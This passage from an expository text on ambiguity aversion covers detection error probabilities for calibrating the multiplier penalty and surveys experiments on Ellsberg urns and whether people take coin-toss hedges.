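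3. Simulate data from the worst-case model and count how often the test wrongly favours the reference model.
4. Average the two error rates to get the detection error probability.

The detection error probability is 50% if the reference and worst-case models are identical, and close to zero if the data are almost always enough to tell them apart. Lowering θ moves the worst-case model further from the reference model, so the probability falls. The decision maker can lower θ until the probability reaches a chosen threshold, often 10% or 20%.

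If annual returns are normal and independent, no simulation is necessary. Suppose the worst-case model shifts the mean by v standard deviations a year. The test favours whichever mean is closer to the observed average, so it goes wrong when that average misses the true mean by more than half the shift in the wrong direction. After T years this has probability

Φ(−v·√T/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the log investor with θ = 1, whose worst-case premium is 3% instead of 6%, v is 0.15. After 100 years the error probability is still Φ(−0.75), or about 23%. It would take about 290 years to bring it down to 10%.

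The next table runs the calculation in reverse. It shows what the same investor would do with 100 years of data and different thresholds.

| Threshold | Shift v | Worst-case premium | θ | Share in the asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05 | 5.0% | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 3.9% | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 2.6% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.9% | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Thresholds of 10% and 20% both sound reasonable, but the investor holds three times as much of the asset under one as under the other. Statistics cannot determine which is right, because the right threshold depends on how cautious the investor wants to be about models that the data have not ruled out.

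How much data to use is also partly a matter of judgement, since old returns may be a poor guide to today's market. With 25 years of data, a threshold of 20% would not rule out any value of θ. Even an investor so doubtful that they buy almost nothing guards against a premium of about zero, and the error probability for that model is 23%, which is above the threshold.

The method is still useful for comparing problems, because a 20% error probability has the same statistical meaning in all of them, unlike a given value of θ. It can also be used to check the claim that doubt about consumption growth explains the equity premium. The shift of 0.29 standard deviations a year in that calculation has an error probability of about 15% after 50 years of annual data and 7% after 100. A person with a long record of data could reasonably have that much doubt, but not much more.

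The test works less well for the option seller. One year of daily returns is enough to distinguish a constant volatility of 25% from one of 20% with an error probability below 1%, but the seller is unsure about next month's volatility, which may differ from the past year's. Detection tests are better suited to stable quantities that are hard to estimate, such as an average return.

### Inferring the penalties from choices

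Strzalecki describes detection error probabilities as a heuristic and suggests complementing them with measurements from Ellsberg's two urns. One can infer θ from how much less a person values the bet with unknown odds than the bet with known odds.

*The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2018) cites a survey of such measurements by Trautmann and van de Kuilen. On average, people gave up about 17% of a bet's expected value to avoid risk and about another 14% to avoid ambiguity. For a bet that pays $100 or nothing, they would therefore accept $41.50 instead of the bet if the odds were known to be even, and $34.50 if the odds were unknown. The utility function u(z) = 2·(1 − 2^(−z/100)) fits the $41.50 figure. It assigns 0 utils to nothing, 1 to $100, 0.5 to $41.50 and 0.425 to $34.50. The estimate of θ is then about 1.65, the value at which an even bet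 that pays 1 util or nothing has a multiplier value of 0.425.

The estimate is hard to apply to larger stakes. If the person were risk-neutral, a $7 gap between the two urns would imply a θ of about $176. With that penalty, the trader's unhedged position, which earns or loses $40,000, would be worth about −$39,900, almost its worst payoff. Penalties estimated from small bets therefore give implausibly low values for large positions unless the economist scales them up with wealth, as Maenhout does.

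For smooth ambiguity preferences, the ξ implied by the same answers also depends on what the person believes about the unknown urn. A value of 0.425 utils implies a ξ of about 0.24 if they think the urn is either 30% or 70% red, and about 0.54 if they think every composition is equally likely.

Separating λ from ξ takes more than one act. Hashidate notes that Hansen and Sargent suggested using detection error probabilities to choose the two penalties, and proposes instead comparing a person's apparent penalty across acts with different exposure to disagreement between the models. The trader's apparent penalty was about $294,000 at 4% exposure and $100,000 at 33%. If the inverse of the penalty is plotted against exposure, a straight line through these two points gives 1/λ at zero exposure and 1/ξ at full exposure. This recovers the original values of $400,000 for λ and $40,000 for ξ.

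Small measurement errors could change the estimate of ξ a lot. Hashidate's investor with two forecasts had an apparent penalty of 1 for the claim on a normal year and about 1.071 for the claim on a boom, whose exposure is only 10%. If an economist measured the second penalty as 1.053, the estimate of ξ would fall from 3 to about 2. The economist also has to know which models the person has in mind and how much weight each one gets, because otherwise the exposures are guesses.

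### What people's answers reveal

This field has produced much more theory than measurement. Bühren, Meier and Pleßner (2021), in *Ambiguity aversion*, review six decades of research and find that in nearly every year, most papers applied a model without data.

Cubitt and colleagues designed their own experiment to estimate beliefs as well as attitudes. Participants saw one bag with seven orange balls and three blue ones, and another with the numbers reversed. A third bag held 12 balls numbered 1 or 2 in unknown proportion, and a ball drawn from it decided which of the first two bags to use. Each participant had some information about the third bag, but what they knew varied. They valued bets that paid €16 if a ball drawn from one of the first two bags was a particular colour, both when they knew which bag it would come from and when they did not.

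Bets on both colours make it possible to separate beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity. Suppose a risk-neutral participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the mostly orange bag will be used, and has a ξ of 0.2 when the prize is 1 util. They value a bet on orange at 0.446 and a bet on blue at 0.385. The orange bet is worth more to them because they think orange is more likely, and the two values add up to 0.831 instead of 1 because they are ambiguity averse.

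Cubitt and colleagues found that ambiguity mattered about as much as risk on average, but that beliefs and ambiguity premiums varied widely. They fitted smooth preferences partly because the results of their earlier experiment, with bets on independent urns, suit such preferences better than the maxmin rule.

Portfolio experiments give less evidence of ambiguity aversion. David Ahn and colleagues asked people to divide a budget between three assets, each of which paid out if a ball of a particular colour was drawn from Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Buying equal amounts of the assets for the two colours with unknown odds removes all ambiguity. The maxmin rule has a kink at that point, so someone who follows it should buy equal amounts over a range of prices, whereas someone with smooth preferences should adjust to every price change. Ahn and colleagues estimated versions of both models and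 could not reject ordinary expected utility for a majority of participants. For the smooth version, they assumed that people gave equal weight to every composition of the urn, an assumption that Cubitt and colleagues avoid.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms behind expected utility and found that people's choices were as consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown as when they were known. But alternatives to expected utility had more to explain when the odds were unknown. Each theory's fit also varied a lot from person to person, so average estimates of θ or ξ may describe few people.

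Some apparent ambiguity aversion may also come from difficulty with two-stage lotteries. Yoram Halevy reported in 2007 that the people who avoided the unknown urn were largely the same people who failed to treat a two-stage lottery with known odds as equivalent to its one-stage version. If that is right, estimates of φ partly measure this failure. However, Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker link in 2015, according to *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022).

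Almost all of this evidence is about ambiguity, because participants know that one of the possible compositions is right. Aydogan, Berger, Bosetti and Liu measured attitudes to risk, ambiguity and misspecification separately, and found that people distinguished the three. This supports a separate λ for misspecification but does not provide a value a trader could use.

### Offering people a hedge

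Schmeidler's axiom links ambiguity aversion to a liking for mixtures of bets, so an obvious test is to offer people a mixture. Experimenters usually do this by flipping a coin to decide which colour a person bets on in the unknown urn. This gives an even chance of winning, just like a bet on the known urn, so people who value the known urn above the unknown one should also value the coin bet above an ordinary bet on the unknown urn. Giving people a bet on each colour instead would guarantee a fixed amount, which would appeal to anyone who dislikes risk, whether or not they dislike ambiguity.

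Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, tried this with 90 people in Mannheim. Participants valued tickets that paid off if a ball from a known or an unknown urn had a particular colour. They also valued a "chameleon ticket" for the unknown urn, whose colour depended on a coin toss. Two people made inconsistent choices, and the answers of the other 88 were as follows:

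| Attitude to ambiguity | Valued the coin more | Neutral | Valued the coin less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 10 | 24 | 14 | 48 |
| Neutral | 2 | 23 | 5 | 30 |
| Seeking | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

The axiom applies most directly to people who valued both colours equally. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse people in that group, only six valued the coin ticket above the single-colour tickets, while 17 were indifferent and 12 valued it less. Dominiak and Schnedler found no significant relationship between attitudes to ambiguity and attitudes to the coin, though ambiguity-averse people were, if anything, more likely to dislike the coin.

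The experiment recorded values only to the nearest five units of a 100-unit prize, but this does not explain the result. Everyone in the ambiguity-averse group had already shown a measurable gap between the urns, and the coin ticket should have closed it. Many experimenters pay for one randomly chosen answer, which adds another lottery. Dominiak and Schnedler avoided this problem by paying for every choice and making a separate draw for each ticket, but this meant that a winning ticket paid only 10 cents. With smooth preferences, φ would have to be extremely concave to produce the aversion they observed at such small stakes.

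Some theorists treat the coin as part of the uncertain state instead of a lottery with known odds. In some models, ambiguity-averse people can then be indifferent to it. That fits the 17 indifferent people but not the 12 who disliked the coin. Treating the coin this way also doesn't reconcile smooth ambiguity preferences with these choices, because an independent fair coin gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn's composition.

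In *Hedging and Ambiguity*, Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016) made the hedge part of a single decision. They asked 178 people to bet €5 on the colour of a ball from a bag of 24 blue and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Each person named one colour to bet on if a coin landed heads and one if it landed tails. Naming different colours gave an even chance of winning whatever the mix of balls, but only about a third of participants did so.

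If participants had chosen at random, 50% would have hedged. The low figure may partly reflect the layout of the form, which listed blue first both times. When the experimenters changed the order for 57 new participants, so that picking the first option each time produced a hedge, 44% hedged, compared with 33% in the corresponding original group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Oechssler and colleagues did not measure participants' attitudes to ambiguity, so some of those who hedged may have been indifferent. Even if all of them were ambiguity-averse, their share was smaller than in a typical experiment, where about half of people avoid the unknown urn.

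The experiment also varied whether the coin toss came before or after the draw, and hedging was about equally common either way. But with around 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (2019), also reports little hedging and no clear effect of order.

### A hedge without a coin

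In the 2022 experiment, Kuzmics and colleagues made the hedge harder to spot by using a slightly more complex problem. The known urn had 49 white balls out of 100, and the unknown urn had only green and yellow ones. Before betting $10 on a colour, participants would see two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn. They had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result.

Of the 27 participants, 17 planned to bet on white whenever the sample had one green and one yellow ball. They could have done better by betting on the colour drawn first. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so this plan wins half the time in those cases, compared with 49% for white.

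Counting one other person who made a similar mistake, 18 of the 27 chose a plan that was worse than another for practically every composition of the urn. Neither multiplier nor smooth ambiguity preferences allow this. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who made such a choice is 46% to 83%. These seem to be the same people who make Ellsberg's choices, since 15 of the 17 said, when asked, that they would have chosen white without the sample draws.

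Kuzmics and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yang and Yao in which participants chose an urn and received one prize if the first ball was white and another if the second was red. The expected number of prizes is one for any composition, and the risk is greatest when the colours are evenly split. Anyone averse to risk should therefore choose the unknown urn, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. Between 27% and 52% of participants, depending on the treatment, violated the theory's predictions.

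### When someone explains the hedge

People may turn down a hedge because they dislike it or because they do not recognise it as a hedge. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tried to distinguish these reasons by showing some participants short videos before they made a single choice. One video explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever colour comes out of the unknown urn. The other pointed out that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed. Neither recommended a choice, and both reminded viewers that a bet on white wins 49% of the time. The table shows what people chose when the coin bet was available.

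| Videos shown | Participants | Known urn (white) | Coin bet | One colour from the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Explanation of the hedge | 48 | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| The opposing argument | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Both | 56 | 23% | 55% | 21% |

Hearing both arguments doubled the share who took the hedge. In parallel treatments, the experimenters did not offer the coin bet but told people they could imagine a coin toss. There, the share choosing white rose from 45% to 58% after both videos, but the increase was not statistically significant. The pattern fits ambiguity aversion better than expected utility, since people moved towards white when it was the only choice with known odds and towards the coin bet when it was offered.

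The videos may have worked partly by suggesting what the experimenters wanted. The opposing video was meant to control for this, but it also raised the share choosing the coin. Even after both videos, 23% chose white when the coin offered better known odds. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the failure to hedge.

### Hedging by accident

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found signs that some people hedge without having hedging explained to them. More than 400 participants chose between a known bag, with one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag with two chips, each red or blue. A win paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one. When people made a single choice, 50% preferred the known bag. Other groups made a choice for each colour, and a die determined which choice counted. In those groups, only 25% to 29%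 preferred the known bag for both colours.

A natural explanation is that the die works like Raiffa's coin. Choosing the unknown bag for both colours gives an even chance of winning €10.20, whatever colours the chips are. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated the two choices as one problem, and that the order of the die roll and the draw made no difference to them.

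The detailed answers leave some doubt. In the groups with exactly two choices, 29% to 34% of people chose each bag once, which does not remove the ambiguity. They may have thought one colour was more likely, or made one choice carelessly, although the answers as a whole did not look random. A follow-up with 215 people, which the pandemic cut short, found a smaller drop of 11 percentage points, not significant at the 5% level. It found no sign that people tossed imaginary coins when they had only one choice to make.

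If Baillon and colleagues are right, experiments that pay for one randomly chosen answer understate ambiguity aversion, because they give participants a free hedge. Cubitt and colleagues' bets on orange and blue were equally likely to count for payment, so the premiums they measured may be too low. Oechssler and colleagues' results led them to the opposite conclusion, that experimenters need not worry much about accidental hedging. They cannot both be right about people in general, but the tasks differed. Choosing the unknown bag twice also earned slightly more money, while naming two colours brought no extra reward.

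### Does the axiom survive?

The uncertainty aversion axiom allows indifference to the coin, so of the 35 people to whom Dominiak and Schnedler's test applied most directly, only the 12 who disliked the coin violated the axiom. The 17 who were indifferent valued a coin bet with an even chance of winning below a bet on the known urn with the same chance, although multiplier and smooth ambiguity preferences both assume that people recognise such bets as equivalent.

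The null results are therefore strong evidence that the axiom doesn't describe how people choose without help, but weaker evidence against it as a guide for people who want to be consistent, since most participants took the hedge once someone had explained it. A trading desk that calculates its losses under several models is more like the participants who had received the explanation.

Tossing a coin to choose between two bets is also an unusual way to hedge. The farmer's contract instead pays more under the forecast in which crop income is low, which people may understand more easily. A closer test would offer ambiguity-averse people two contracts that are equally good hedges under the average forecast, only one of which pays more under the model in which they do badly. Someone who bought equal amounts of both would be acting as if only the average forecast mattered.
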